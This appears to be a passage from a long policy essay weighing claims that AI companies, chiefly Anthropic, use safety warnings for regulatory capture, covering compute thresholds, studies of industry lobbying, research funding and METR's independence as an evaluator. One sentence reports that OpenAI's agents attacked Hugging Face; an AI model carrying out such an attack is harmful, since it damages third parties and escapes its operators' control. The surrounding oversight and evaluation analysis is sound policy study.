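The conservative columnist Erick Erickson made a narrower argument in Townhall. He complained that Amodei called for audits in his September essay, whose fixed costs hurt startups most, but didn't mention product liability, which would cost Anthropic more. Erickson disclosed at the end of the column that Anthropic's model, Claude, had written nearly all of it at his request and had described the campaign as looking like regulatory capture. Claude's agreement isn't additional evidence, because it was writing on Erickson's instructions.

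Erickson is right about fixed costs in general, but Meta, which he names as the competitor most exposed to the new rules, is a poor example. By his figures, Meta made over $60 billion in profit in a year, while Anthropic lost between $10 billion and $15 billion from 2021 to 2025. The cost of an audit can't ruin Meta. A rule against releasing open-weight models might hurt it badly, but that objection isn't about fixed costs.

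The proposed waiting period also differs from an audit because it would apply to companies that use a significantly more capable frontier model to build the next one, mostly the leaders. A startup with a weaker model could keep working while Anthropic waited, so the rule might well help challengers if the law defined "frontier" narrowly enough to exclude them.

Amodei says that the regulation Anthropic supports "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". HotAir published a claim that Anthropic's draft legislation nevertheless defines a frontier model as one trained with 10^25 operations, although the most advanced models now use about 10^27. If a training run with 10^27 operations costs $1 billion, and costs rise in proportion to computing, a run with 10^25 would cost about $10 million, which many startups can raise.

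If HotAir's account of the draft is accurate, this threshold is the best evidence of regulatory capture in this episode, because the rules would cover challengers well behind Anthropic. There are innocent explanations. The EU uses the same number, so Anthropic's lobbyists could have copied an outdated standard, and the bill's revenue minimum would exempt most small companies. But the number is lower than the 10^26 in the California law that Anthropic endorsed, and a company that wants to regulate only the frontier should be willing to raise it.

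Erickson's point about liability applies more to the September essay than to Anthropic's record, since in 2024 the company asked California to rely more on liability after a disaster and less on enforcement beforehand. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators were considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and government auditors could test their products. But a duty that only the secretary can enforce doesn't compensate anyone, and the same negotiators were considering whether to block some state laws on AI risks. It therefore matters to Erickson's argument whether victims would be able to sue.

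### Why the warnings came when they did

Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that it was "very suspicious timing asking for pacing" just as cheap Chinese open-weight models were winning customers from American companies. Axios had reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning American policymakers about those models. Loke believes the companies have some real safety concerns and some commercial anxiety.

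The September date is little help in judging motive, because either of two developments that summer would have given a sincere company good reason to speak up. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and AI began to do much more of the work of building AI. Amodei had also asked the Senate for a system of tests and audits in 2023, when cheap Chinese models were much less of a threat.

His argument for waiting until 2026 also deserves some suspicion. He wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about dangerous ones, and he compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is plausible, but it places the right time to slow down after Anthropic had reached the front. Alberto observes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI,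 now dominate progress at the front.

A slowdown would make little sense as a way to beat Chinese competitors unless something also slowed them. Suppose Chinese open-weight models are four months behind, roughly the gap Mozilla estimated in a September report, and American companies cut their pace by half. If the Chinese companies kept their pace, they would catch up in eight months, which is less than the extra year or two Amodei hoped to gain.

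The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wanted restrictions on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. These requests would all protect Anthropic's business, but a sincere advocate of slowing down would need them too, since the least careful companies could otherwise overtake the rest. China's state-run Global Times called the September essay a "Cold War playbook".

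HotAir argues both that a slowdown is impossible because China won't take part and that the real aim of slowing down is to push non-Western models out of the market. Amodei's five principles don't include a ban on Chinese models. Such a ban in a later bill would strongly support Loke's suspicion, especially if it covered models that had passed the same safety tests as American ones.

Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook thought the September warnings were meant to please investors before the companies went public. AI-related shares fell around the world on the Monday after Amodei's essay, but buyers of Anthropic's shares might still have valued a reputation for caution, especially if rules were coming anyway.

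Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November, so it no longer needed to attract buyers for the offering when Amodei published his second essay. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, Anthropic's shares rose 5% that day, although he had just announced a delay in training its next model. One day's trading in a newly listed share is very weak evidence, but if anything it slightly favours Rolfes, because it shows that announcing restraint needn't frighten shareholders. Founders and employees also usually have to wait months after a listing before they can sell their shares, so they still had an interest in the price after the offering.

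### Promises in place of a law

Conrad Stosz, the former head of the government's testing centre, objected in September that companies wanted to choose their own evaluators. He also found it unclear what an "embedded evaluator" was. He said evaluators welcome more access but need to be able to investigate thoroughly without losing their independence.

In his November plan, Amodei comes close to accepting Stosz's point, since the government would supply or license the evaluators and its testing centre could set the thresholds. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had already introduced a similar proposal, the Frontier Act, which would let a Commerce Department official license independent organisations to assess AI companies. Until Congress passes a law like this, companies can still choose who checks them, and Stosz's criticism applies to the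 evaluators now working at Anthropic.

Daniel Kokotajlo complained that all the talk would use up the public's willingness to act. The White House accord supports his view, because in less than three weeks a call for limits on the pace of AI had turned into a voluntary agreement with no such limits. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a stricter proposal, a bill to ban "superintelligence" permanently.

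Still, the companies may not have had much political will to divert. Trump rejected new rules within days of the September essay, and the House had only a week left before its break for the midterm elections. If Anthropic had wanted the subject dropped, it would also have had little reason to ask a more sympathetic Congress for a power to block the company's own models. A better test of Kokotajlo's theory will be whether the companies defend that power once legislators start writing the details.

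Some companies openly opposed the idea. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, took a call from Trump on stage at a conference and agreed that there had been too much alarm about AI. He said companies could choose to pace themselves. Nvidia sells the chips used to train AI models, so a slowdown could cost it a lot of money, and Huang's reassurance deserves the same suspicion as Amodei's warning. Nvidia did sign the White House accord, which lets each company set its own pace of development.

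## What studies of industry influence on policy have found

Lobbying records show what particular companies wanted from particular bills. Several groups of researchers have looked for wider patterns by interviewing policy experts, coding news articles, counting the sources cited in comments to regulators, and reading the reports of state AI committees. They found a lot of industry influence, mostly in favour of weaker rules or none, and very little sign that companies gained this influence by warning of extinction.

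### What policy experts feared

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 anonymous interviews from January and February 2024. Two were with people who worked or had worked for Congress, five with academics or other researchers, and the rest with people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

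Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies, self-regulation in place of law, and duties placed on the companies that use a model instead of the one that built it. OpenAI had asked the European Union for something like the last of these in 2022.

Only three interviewees discussed the use of AI policy against competitors, and two of them doubted that it was happening. A think-tank executive said developers weren't yet trying to use regulation to protect themselves from competitors because they hadn't managed to commercialise their products. That reason no longer holds, since the leading developers now take in tens of billions of dollars a year. An economist said regulatory barriers to entry don't matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. That argument holds up better, but it applies only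 to companies trying to reach the frontier. A badly chosen regulatory threshold could still burden a startup that trains much cheaper models.

The interviewee who came closest to the popular charge was a former congressional staffer, who said a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that its competitors have to spend money to catch up while it avoids new spending. Critics suspect Anthropic of the same motive for supporting laws on safety frameworks. Another interviewee, a policy analyst, thought some companies might sincerely put public safety first. The head of a think tank said more self-interested companies could exploit the positions of sincere ones, which resembles Yandle's account of Baptists and bootleggers, except that here both groups are companies.

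Most of the experts did not think that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues warn against declaring that capture has happened while the debate is still going on, partly because lobbyists can use the accusation. They cite a 2021 study of Boston, where complaints about regulatory capture helped justify deregulating the ride-for-hire industry. They also question the sincerity of companies whose accusations of capture seem to serve their own interests. Their examples include Andreessen Horowitz and LeCun, then at Meta.

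These interviews record what some well-placed people believed in early 2024. The sample wasn't random, and the interviewer showed each expert a table of ways to influence policy before asking which mattered most, so the answers partly reflect what was in the table. Some answers have also dated quickly. Only four experts called donations and gifts an important channel, but two years later the rival AI campaign networks spent well over $100 million on the midterm elections.

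### The arguments companies use

Experts described agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than any other kind of influence, and advocacy such as lobbying in 13. Their examples were mostly of companies arguing against regulation by telling policymakers that rules would make America lose its race with China, that open-source software drives growth, or that governments had to choose between safety and innovation. The interviews are therefore weak support for the popular charge, even though making legislators think about extinction would also set their agenda.

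One interviewee described executives who dismissed outside experts as out of date and who said that anyone who understood the engineering would know not to be afraid of AI. These executives were using their technical standing to calm fears. None of the paper's examples of agenda-setting is a warning of extinction, although a British expert said that companies hold workshops to influence which harms policymakers consider most important. Those workshops could cover extinction.

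Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), looked for the same kinds of influence in the news. They listed 27 "capture mechanisms", such as lobbying, private meetings and hiring former officials, and found 249 instances in 100 articles. The most common argument accompanying them was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. Others were appeals to the national interest or competitiveness, or claims that legislators don't understand the technology. Nearly all of the 11 recurring arguments favour fewer, later or voluntary rules.

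Existential risk is not among the 11 arguments or the 27 mechanisms. The nearest mechanisms are "hyping technologies", promoting what AI can do without evidence, and "ethics washing", in which a company poses as a guardian of safety without doing much about it. We can infer little from the absence of existential risk among the mechanisms, because annotators had to choose from a fixed list that had an entry for playing down risks but none for exaggerating them.

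The absence of extinction risk from the arguments is better evidence, because the annotators described the arguments in their own words. The first group of articles also covered October 2023 to February 2024, including Britain's AI safety summit, when extinction was often in the news. But the annotators were looking for arguments that justify capture, and they may not have thought of a warning as such an argument.

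The choice of articles strongly affected the results. Twenty-five came from the researchers' own collection, which deliberately focused on regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters articles from three periods around international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first set but only 3% of the second, and officials moving between government and industry appeared in 24% of the first and 5% of the second. The totals for all 100 articles are therefore a poor measure of how common each practice is. The coverage ends in March 2025, seven months before Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering and more than a year before the 2026 proposals to slow AI down.

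The coding required a lot of judgement. Two people read each article separately, and they initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. For 35 articles they had none in common. For example, one annotator counted Mistral's partnership with a German defence startup as economic coercion of a government, and the other did not. They then agreed that coercion should cover only explicit threats, and dropped the label. The pairs settled other differences by discussion too, and left out any mechanism they couldn't agree on.

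Discussion between the two annotators can correct mistakes but not a bias they share. Birhane and colleagues are open about their view, and conclude that policymakers should treat the industry's power as an emergency. Their data can't support a conclusion that strong because, as they say, they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. They counted a company's breach of copyright law as a mechanism of capture whether or not any policy changed. Their list of mechanisms was so broad that it isn't surprising they found at least one in all but 11 of the Reuters articles.

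News coverage may also be skewed towards the industry. In a content analysis that Birhane and colleagues cite, 67% of the New York Times's quotations about AI came from representatives of technology companies and 6% from civil society. This gives companies a large audience, whether they are warning about extinction or complaining about regulation.

### What officials hear and what they write

American agencies usually invite public comments on a proposed rule and consider them before making the rule final. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner warns that well-resourced participants can gain an advantage in this process by submitting huge amounts of technical information, a problem she calls information capture. AI companies seem well placed to do this, since they know more about their models than anyone else.

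In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules or requests for information about AI, after removing duplicates and comments shorter than two pages. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while comments of the same length from universities and civil society groups cited more than nine. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which mostly cited websites.

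Businesses were also no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work. Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55% of all self-citations, and those 38 included 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses. But 64% of businesses' citations to their own research were to preprints, papers that have not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities.

Tran and colleagues think these results conflict with companies' calls for "evidence-based policymaking", which they suspect may be a way to delay rules. The cigarette executives Kayser-Bril describes asked for more evidence to delay rules too. But a small number of citations doesn't show that a comment had little effect. A company can describe internal tests that nobody else has seen, and a regulator may find that more useful than nine academic papers. The business category also includes companies that don't develop AI, so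 the average may not describe OpenAI or Anthropic.

Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, which suggests that companies leave much of the legal argument to the associations that represent them. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI. A company could therefore call for rules in its own name while its trade association argues against them, so anyone checking a company's sincerity should look at both.

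State governments are another place to look for the effect of the warnings. *Regulating AI: Where U.S. State Policy and HCI (Mis)align* (Migineishvili, Gao et al., 2026) found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI, and that 18 of those had published reports. It compared the risks in these reports with those in the AI Risk Repository, a database built from 65 documents that classify AI risks.

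| Risk | Share of the research documents | Share of the state reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | about 15% |
| Concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits | 41% | 16% |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 61% |

If companies were trying to make state officials worry about rogue AI, they failed with these committees, even though they had access to them. New Jersey's committee drew on 35 outside contributors, 19 from industry and only three from civic groups, and Kentucky's heard from Microsoft and Google. The committees' reports are mostly enthusiastic about AI. Migineishvili and colleagues scored how thoroughly the 18 reports discussed AI in government services, and gave benefits 30 points out of a possible 36 and risks 21. No report mentioned any risks of AI in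 agriculture. New Jersey's committee urged the state to adopt AI quickly because "the learning curve is too steep to allow delay".

A more ordinary reason for the missing extinction warnings is that many of the committees were asked to help their state's economy or improve its public services, and a chapter on rogue AI would have seemed out of place in their reports. The sample also leaves out much of the legislative work on catastrophic risk. New York, which passed the RAISE Act, is not among the 18 states, and California's report dates from 2023, before Wiener introduced SB 1047. Warnings may have influenced the legislators who wrote those bills without reaching the committees.

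### Safety measures in place of law

The charge of self-interest fits the evidence better if companies use talk of safety to avoid binding rules. Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), as summarised by Tran and colleagues, that technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. A company can then sincerely support safety research and still benefit when officials accept the results in place of a law.

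Some of the experts interviewed in 2024 had noticed something similar. One said that announcements such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the voluntary commitments that companies made at the White House in 2023 "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. California's SB 53 later made one such practice, publishing a safety framework, compulsory for large developers. Wei and colleagues add that such agenda-setting is not always harmful. A legislature that has never regulated frontier models may sensibly start with an existing practice.

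Companies can also benefit when the argument becomes technical. The former congressional staffer compared this to debating strategy with an army that produces all the statistics. Even a sincere company has an advantage, because it designed the tests and knows their weaknesses. Outside auditors could reduce that advantage, but a technology policy expert pointed out that auditors attend the same conferences as the people they audit and may come to see things the same way. The embedded evaluators Amodei proposed in 2026 would spend far more time with a company's staff than auditors do at conferences.

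Industry influence can affect official rules such as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Birhane and colleagues write that industry took part in drafting the code and that successive drafts grew weaker, until protections for human rights became optional. The code could also matter outside Europe, since OpenAI asked California to accept a company's signature on it as compliance with SB 53.

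Corporate Europe Observatory has collected documents on the lobbying behind the AI Act. In a 2023 report that Birhane and colleagues quote, it blamed exemptions for some important products and weaker safety obligations on years of direct pressure, "covert groups" and experts funded by technology companies. Such documents are better evidence than interviews or news articles because they can show who asked for what, and when. But the observatory is a campaign group, so it has a reason to publish the most damaging ones. And when a draft was weakened in the way a company requested, the change may also have had other causes, such as the French and German governments' wish to protect their own startups.

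### Policy without the companies

None of these studies measures what governments would have done if the companies had stayed silent, so we can't tell from them how much influence the companies had. New York's RAISE Act, for example, lost its ban on risky releases after Andreessen Horowitz and others objected to the bill, which looks like influence. But the governor may have wanted to match California's law anyway, in which case the bill would have lost the ban without their objections.

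Some state committees heard from more companies than others, so their reports could be compared to see whether those that heard from more were more enthusiastic about AI. Even a large difference wouldn't show that the companies caused it, because a state hoping for a data center may already favor AI and is more likely to invite Microsoft. With only 18 reports, it would be very hard to separate the two explanations.

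Comments to regulators are easier to trace, but many of the requests in Tran and colleagues' sample have not led to a rule, so there is no outcome to compare them with. Findings on other federal rules conflict. Susan Webb Yackee and others found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. Alexander Love studied 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that the binding text did not change in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment. He thinks agencies often cite comments to protect themselves in court. An agency's citation of a company's comment is therefore poor evidence that the company got what it wanted.

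The studies also group together companies that want different things. Birhane and colleagues use "Big AI" to cover Anthropic and OpenAI together with Meta, Amazon, Apple, Nvidia and others. If nine companies out of ten lobbied for weaker rules and the tenth lobbied for a barrier to entry, a study of all ten would correctly find that the industry as a whole wants weaker rules, but that finding would not apply to the tenth company. These findings therefore count against the claim that AI companies in general use fear to obtain strict regulation, but they don't rule out that Anthropic does, and its record of supporting regulation most needs explaining.

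Industry influence may even have kept some barriers to entry from rising. If opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta led to the veto of SB 1047, it also spared future challengers the cost of the bill's audits and shutdown controls.

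## Who funds and produces AI safety research

Legislators learn much of what they know about AI risk from researchers. If companies influence which risks those researchers study, the companies can affect policy without lobbying, so their influence won't appear in lobbying records.

### How companies can influence a field without giving orders

Companies influence research most obviously by hiring. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70% of new AI PhDs went to industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Industry also built 96% of the largest models in 2021, compared with 11% in 2010. These figures predate ChatGPT, and competition for staff has since become fiercer. Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluator METR, complained about "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies in a fundraising post (elizabethbarnes, in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*). A student who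 hopes for one of those jobs has a reason to work on problems the companies care about, even if she has no contact with them.

Few universities can afford to train a frontier model, so their researchers study small models or whatever the companies let them use. Companies also control how much outsiders see. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic was developing in October 2026. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, was in that tier, and Anthropic said it would consider giving the group more access after SecureBio's review. SecureBio therefore had good reason to consider how its conclusions could affect its access, even if Anthropic never mentions them when it decides.

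Companies also give grants. In 2023 OpenAI, with support from former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, offered $10 million for research on controlling AI smarter than people. With a grant like this, the company chooses the research topic but leaves researchers free to reach any conclusion.

### Which risks company researchers study

If companies influence research, we'd expect their researchers to publish a lot about problems that make products worse and little about harms that could lead to lawsuits. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from an OpenAI model, Strauss's team classified 1,178 of the papers as research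 on safety and reliability.

Company researchers concentrated on aligning and testing models, mostly before release, and largely left research on bias to universities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities.

Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk uses of AI, such as "clinician" and "misinformation". Their most quoted result is that just 4% of company papers contained any of these words, but the figure for universities was only slightly higher, at 6%. The differences are clearer within individual topics. The table converts their counts into rates per 1,000 papers on generative AI.

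| Topic | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Medical settings | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 16 | 8 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising, hiring and other commercial uses | 3 | 4 |
| Audits and disclosure | 5 | 4 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Companies published on errors at twice the universities' rate, which fits the commercial explanation, since customers dislike a chatbot that makes things up. They published much less on misinformation and medicine. But universities, which have no chatbot to sell, ignored persuasion and addiction almost as completely as the companies did, possibly because only the companies have records of how people use their products.

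The search probably undercounts the companies' work because it left out system cards, the long reports that companies publish with new models, which often discuss persuasion and flattery. Some counts are also tiny; the copyright row, for example, includes two company papers and three university ones.

Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and what they call "x-risk" ideology, which treats the model itself as the source of danger. We can't tell from the paper counts which explanation is right, because a company would test its models heavily before release whether it feared them or preferred not to publicise what happened afterwards. The researchers' own funding came partly from the Omidyar Network, which has long supported efforts to rein in large technology companies.

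In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) similarly searched papers at the leading AI conferences. The number of safety papers grew from about 600 in 2022 to more than 2,000 in 2025, when they made up roughly 12% of all papers. Only ten papers from 2025 concerned effects on users' minds. Two dealt with addiction, and none with people losing skills because they rely on AI.

One of the five reasons Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest is that industry has captured academic research, a suspicion shared by some of the experts interviewed in 2024. Chalkidis and Søgaard admit that their list relies heavily on their own perception. Some of their other reasons don't depend on industry capture. For example, researchers can recognise a violent reply in a single conversation, but they might take years to notice that someone has forgotten how to write. Chalkidis and Søgaard also didn't count papers on loss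 of control, so their figures can't show whether research on extinction displaced research on addiction.

### Safetywashing

Companies can also influence a field through the tests they use to measure progress. Critics use "safetywashing", modelled on "greenwashing", to mean presenting ordinary product improvements as safety improvements. In 2024 Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and others published a study of how easily this could happen.

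Researchers gathered the scores of dozens of language models on ordinary tests of ability, such as mathematics and general knowledge. They combined these into one capability score for each model, using the weighted average that best captured the differences between models (the first principal component). Then they checked how closely each safety test's scores correlated with the capability scores. If the correlation is near 1, the safety test adds little information beyond the ability tests.

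Scores on many popular safety tests correlated highly with models' general capability. One was TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A company could therefore train a bigger model, as it already planned to, and report the higher TruthfulQA score as progress on safety. Several bias tests had low correlations with capability, and on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models scored as more dangerous.

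A test with a high correlation can still be useful, since users benefit if bigger models repeat fewer falsehoods. But companies don't need a safety budget to provide that benefit. The study didn't show that companies choose such tests to mislead. Hendrycks's organisation published the 2023 extinction statement, so this criticism of the industry came from people who take existential risk very seriously.

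### A small community

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI safety community that grew out of the study of existential risk and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The paper examines four of the community's activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. These activities recruit people, teach them a common vocabulary and reward work on questions the community already considers important. Its members then take jobs in companies, universities and government.

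Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, found the same overlaps among the twelve organizations in the AI Evaluator Forum, which promotes independent tests of AI. A board member of METR, one of the twelve, had been a founding adviser to Transluce, which is also in the forum. The head of Guidelight, a third member organization, had worked for OpenAI and for Longview Philanthropy, a charity whose pooled funds support METR.

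A community like this can easily mistake agreement among friends for independent confirmation. But most specialised fields also have their own conferences, funders and jargon. The community includes some of the companies' harshest critics, such as Daniel Kokotajlo and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt AI development. Their presence suggests that the community's main function is not to protect the companies' market position.

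### Anthropic's investors and METR

Three investors in Anthropic's first large funding round, in 2021, are also major donors to AI safety work. Anthropic's announcement named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the lead investor. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt also took part. Tallinn gives largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Schmidt through Schmidt Sciences. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give through Good Ventures, a foundation advised by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

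In September 2026, days after Amodei proposed METR as an embedded evaluator, the writer Kevin Bass alleged that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares were paying for Anthropic's safety checks. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the allegation without checking it. Sacks and Erickson made similar charges. The table compares the main allegations with disclosures by the people and organisations concerned.

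| Alleged tie | What the disclosures show |
|---|---|
| Moskovitz led Anthropic's first large funding round (Townhall) | Wrong. Tallinn led it and Moskovitz took part |
| Moskovitz's charitable money includes Anthropic shares | Confirmed by Moskovitz, who says a foundation holds all of them |
| Moskovitz's money supports METR | Unconfirmed. METR names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving among its donors, but its list isn't complete and includes pooled funds |
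| Tallinn's money supports METR | Probably true. METR lists donations recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Moskovitz's money supports journalism about AI risk | Confirmed. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) names Coefficient Giving as its main funder, and says funders have no say in its stories |
| METR's staff are close to Anthropic's | Confirmed by METR |
| Anthropic pays METR | METR denies it, but accepts large amounts of free computing credit from AI companies |

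METR's donor list also includes Schmidt Sciences, founded by one of Anthropic's first investors, and individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic.

According to Protos, Forbes put Moskovitz's donated stake at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic. At the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, that would be worth up to $7.7 billion. Moskovitz says he gets "no personal benefit", which may well be true, but a foundation with that much of its wealth in one company has a reason to want it to succeed.

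Townhall overstates the connection when it says that "the people who own Anthropic" fund the movement to regulate it, since Moskovitz's foundation owns less than 1% of the company. It also reports that the first three accounts to spread Jacob Coxon's resignation post belonged to people whose groups had received money through Tallinn's fund, but it names neither the groups nor the grants. If this is true, Tallinn was funding groups whose people publicised an accusation that a company he had invested in was gambling with people's lives. He might have expected strict rules to help Anthropic eventually, but spreading that accusation would be an unlikely way to raise the value of his shares.

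Tallinn also helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012, nine years before he invested in Anthropic. He probably invested because he was already worried about AI.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, also has a family tie to Anthropic. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at the company. When Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that Karnofsky lived in the same house as Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, and was engaged to Dario's sister Daniela. The disclosure was frank, but it also showed how close a large donor was to the laboratory it was funding.

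### Is METR independent?

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and calls accurate and impartial assessments its "highest priority". Barnes once wrote that METR was open to donations from company employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and gave less than half its funds, but METR now refuses any donation made by employees of frontier companies or at their direction. It announced $71 million of new commitments over six months in 2026, so it could probably buy computing credit if a company stopped providing it for free.

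But it can't buy access to unreleased models or internal records. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The essay quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with ties as close as some of these would have to withdraw from an audit. METR has also recently hired people from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two of the companies it examines, according to Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR*.

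In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). We can't infer much about METR's independence from the conclusion itself, because it was awkward for a company calling for a slower pace but might have pleased investors about to buy Anthropic's shares.

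METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a disclosure that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the details would give rivals "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a good reason on both safety and commercial grounds. A government inspector could at least have read the removed evidence and told the public whether METR had understood it correctly.

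Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that one evaluator who worked on the November report was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time. METR disclosed this itself. But the AI Evaluator Forum's standard covers only whether evaluators work for the company or its direct competitors during the evaluation, so the correct answer on its checklist was "No". By comparison, the journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous four years.

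The same standard bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but doesn't bar a rival from doing so. In November OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025, and the standard would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. There is no evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Any bias from the investment would presumably make Goodfire harsher on OpenAI, so ties to AI companies don't always lead to lenient reviews.

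Better sources of money are hard to find. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research says it wants evaluation to resemble larger, established industries, where evaluators usually charge for their work. But Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, give the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that ignored signs of fraud at Enron while auditing the company and earning millions from it in consulting fees. Donations avoid that problem, but many of the people rich enough and worried enough about AI to fund an evaluator have invested in AI companies. Governments could pay, and METR already receives some money from Britain's AI Security Institute. However, an official evaluator would still have to hire from the same small community.

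### How safety frameworks became law

Critics say that companies write their own rules and then persuade legislators to adopt them. Safety frameworks are the best example, though the idea didn't come entirely from the companies. METR says it prototyped the approach, which matches a developer's safeguards to the measured abilities of its models. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had left OpenAI in 2022, partly because she thought a neutral organisation should develop such tests, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. Anthropic published the first well-known framework in September 2023, and its main rivals followed.

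*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) set out what a law might require two months before Anthropic's framework appeared. Eight of its 24 listed authors were affiliated with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research lab. Three of the six lead authors worked for OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The paper states that listed authors and their employers do not necessarily endorse every claim.

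Anderljung and colleagues thought self-regulation was unlikely to be enough. They proposed that developers assess the risks of their models, let outside experts examine the models, decide how to release each one according to its risks, and monitor it for dangers afterwards. They would also require developers to register with and report to a regulator, and they considered enforcing the rules through penalties and by requiring a licence to release or even develop a frontier model.

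In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), Karnofsky compared early company frameworks to a "minimum viable product", a rough first version that a company improves through use. He wanted policymakers to encourage this process instead of choosing between detailed rules and delay, and suggested that critics should focus less on the frameworks' lack of rigour than on how often companies revise them. He joined Anthropic the following month. His argument is reasonable for a new technology, but it also gives companies a lot of time to assess their own work.

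California, New York and Illinois have enacted much of the 2023 plan, including published safety frameworks, in their transparency laws. In September 2026 California's governor signed one law setting standards for organisations that verify AI systems and another creating a register of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was behind both laws, warned that evaluators still sign contracts with the companies they evaluate.

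None of these states requires a licence, the one proposed duty that could have stopped a company from releasing a model. Legislators have mostly adopted duties that leading companies had already accepted voluntarily. This fits the suspicion that companies use safety policies to prevent stricter rules much better than it fits the idea that company researchers were designing a barrier to entry, since the licence was the part of the plan that could have become one. The framework laws also let each company write the framework it must follow, so it can rewrite a promise it finds inconvenient.

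### A worry older than the companies

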